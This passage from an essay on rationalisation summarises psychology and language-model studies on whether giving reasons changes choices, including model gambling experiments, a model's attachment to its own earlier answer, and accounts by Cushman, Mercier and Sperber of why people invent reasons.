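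Giving reasons can also bring a model's choices closer to a standard of good judgement. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100, and give either no explanation, one sentence, or a short mathematical justification. Most conversational models chose more like someone maximising their average winnings when they had to add a sentence of explanation, though the mathematical justification often helped less. One conversational model, Claude Haiku 4.5, moved away from that standard with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed, and they may already have worked through their reasons in their thinking text, whatever the prompt requested.

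This is roughly the reverse of the result with jam. Wilson and colleagues' account suggests that this is because anyone can write down the calculation that gives the best reason for taking a gamble, but people may find it hard to put into words their best reason for preferring a jam. However, Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles and didn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it.

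### An answer labelled as one's own

A model can also stick to an answer without giving any reason for it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and let it answer again. Sometimes its first answer was still visible, and sometimes they had replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer.

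When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. The effect therefore depended on whose answer the model was told it was seeing. The model also wasn't merely copying. On an easy task with even and odd numbers, it changed the visible answer about three quarters of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one.

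Although the model favoured its own answer, it also overweighted opposing advice. When its answer was hidden, it gave that advice about two and a half times the weight it deserved. This helps to explain why Wu's models usually gave in to open pressure, even after they had corrected a false record of their choice. Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so we don't know whether defending its answer would have made the model more likely to keep it.

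An explanation given after an answer may not change later answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), Lee gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked which came from a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The 17-year-old's was the most formal, and several models confidently attributed it to an adult. Once told the truth, the models explained how they had reached their answers. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". But with no information about where the answers came from, it matched only 23 per cent of them to the right writer, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and it was the most confident of the six.

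This doesn't show that explaining a mistake fails to improve judgement. Every conversation started afresh, so an explanation couldn't have helped with the next attempt, and a model that makes more mistakes has more occasions to apologise. In a more relevant part of the study, Lee added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to consider that writers adapt to their readers. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent, though the three weakest models didn't detectably improve. A relevant consideration can therefore change a model's answer if it is available when the model answers.

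### What invented reasons might be for

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that making up reasons for one's actions and then believing them may be useful, although it looks like a defect. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or custom, which often contain information that the person has never put into words. By inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, people can extract some of that information and use it in later reasoning. Cushman calls this a useful fiction because the invented reasons did not produce the action but may still be true.

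Suppose a woman has always avoided basement flats without thinking about it, because her parents did. Someone asks why, and she says that basements are damp. Damp played no part in her habit, but it may well be why her family formed it. Now that she has given this reason, she can apply it to other flats and check one on the third floor for damp, which the habit would never have led her to do.

This works only if whatever produced the behaviour was sensitive to something that matters. If she chose flat A because of the coffee and concludes that she must care a great deal about light, her conclusion rests on an accident. The swapped faces and reversed political answers are worse cases, because the experimenter chose the "behaviour" that people explained. Cushman can reply that rationalisation, like eyesight, may be worth having even if experiments can make it go wrong. That seems fair, but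 whether it helps overall depends on how often unreasoned choices outside the laboratory contain good information, which nobody has measured.

*Rationalization is Rational* appeared with replies from other researchers. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argued that rationalisation is rare and that people mostly reason before they act, so rationalisation needs no grand explanation. Jake Quilty-Dunn replied that people reduce dissonance to keep seeing themselves as competent and moral. He considers the change of attitude irrational, and useful mainly because it keeps people motivated. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka pointed out that a rationalisation can improve decisions by making beliefs less accurate. They suggested that its main benefit is to make people predictable, and so more attractive as partners.

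In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and only rarely to work out what to do. This would explain why people judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's. In a 2016 experiment that Mercier ran with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the Lund psychologists, participants saw some of their own earlier arguments presented as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument.

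The poster study is harder for this view to explain, because the women's choices changed even though they chose alone and expected nobody to read their reasons. Mercier and Sperber could say that people prepare their defence in advance, and so lean towards whatever they could justify if asked. The women may have done this out of habit. That would also explain why they later regretted their choices, since they would see the poster every day and have to justify it at most once.

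The philosophers Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin argued in 2015 that a person who explains herself is partly making a commitment. When the woman tells her friend that she values light, he can hold her to it, and she has a motive to live up to it. Even if her statement is false about the choice she has made, her later choices may make it true. This fits how people treat one another, and it would make her predictable in the way that Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka describe. But her later choices can't make the statement a correct answer to her friend's question, which was about the flat she had already chosen.

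These accounts could all be partly right, since a habit can serve several purposes, but they predict different things. If rationalising serves mainly to extract information, people should do it as much in private as in company, and should drop a reason once they learn that an accident produced the behaviour. If it serves to persuade or to commit, people should hold on to their reasons more firmly when they have an audience. Strandberg's study could have tested this by having half the participants write their arguments for themselves alone and half defend them to someone they expected to meet again.

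### A reason that becomes a cause

When her friend kept pressing her, the woman said she wanted to be in a good mood because cheerful people get more done. Suppose she made this up on the spot. A year later she has to move, and she turns down a bright flat for a darker one with a quiet study, because she has come to think of herself as someone who wants to get things done. If her friend asks why, she can give the same answer as before, and this time it is true, because the reason she made up after her first choice helped cause her second.

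When an interviewer keeps asking why, as market researchers do in laddering, the questions may give the respondent a reason she didn't have before. She might then repeat that reason next month and buy according to it, so neither check can confirm that it was behind her original preference. An experimenter could test whether giving a reason changes a preference by having tenants choose a flat, then tossing a coin to decide whether each of them defends the choice by its light or by its quiet. The coin can't have influenced the first choice. If tenants who had to argue from quiet later pay £30 a month more for it than those who argued from light, then giving the reason made quiet matter more to them.

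The same test would work on a language model within a single conversation, where the invented reason remains part of its input. The reason would normally have no effect in a new conversation, because explaining an answer doesn't change the model's parameters. A person can't start afresh in this way, so the reason stays with her after the test.

Acquiring a reason for a preference may leave a person worse off. Suppose she at first wanted to feel better for no further reason, so nothing she learned about productivity could have counted against wanting it. If she now wants it partly because cheerful people get more done, and then reads that they don't, she may start to wonder whether a good mood is worth having.
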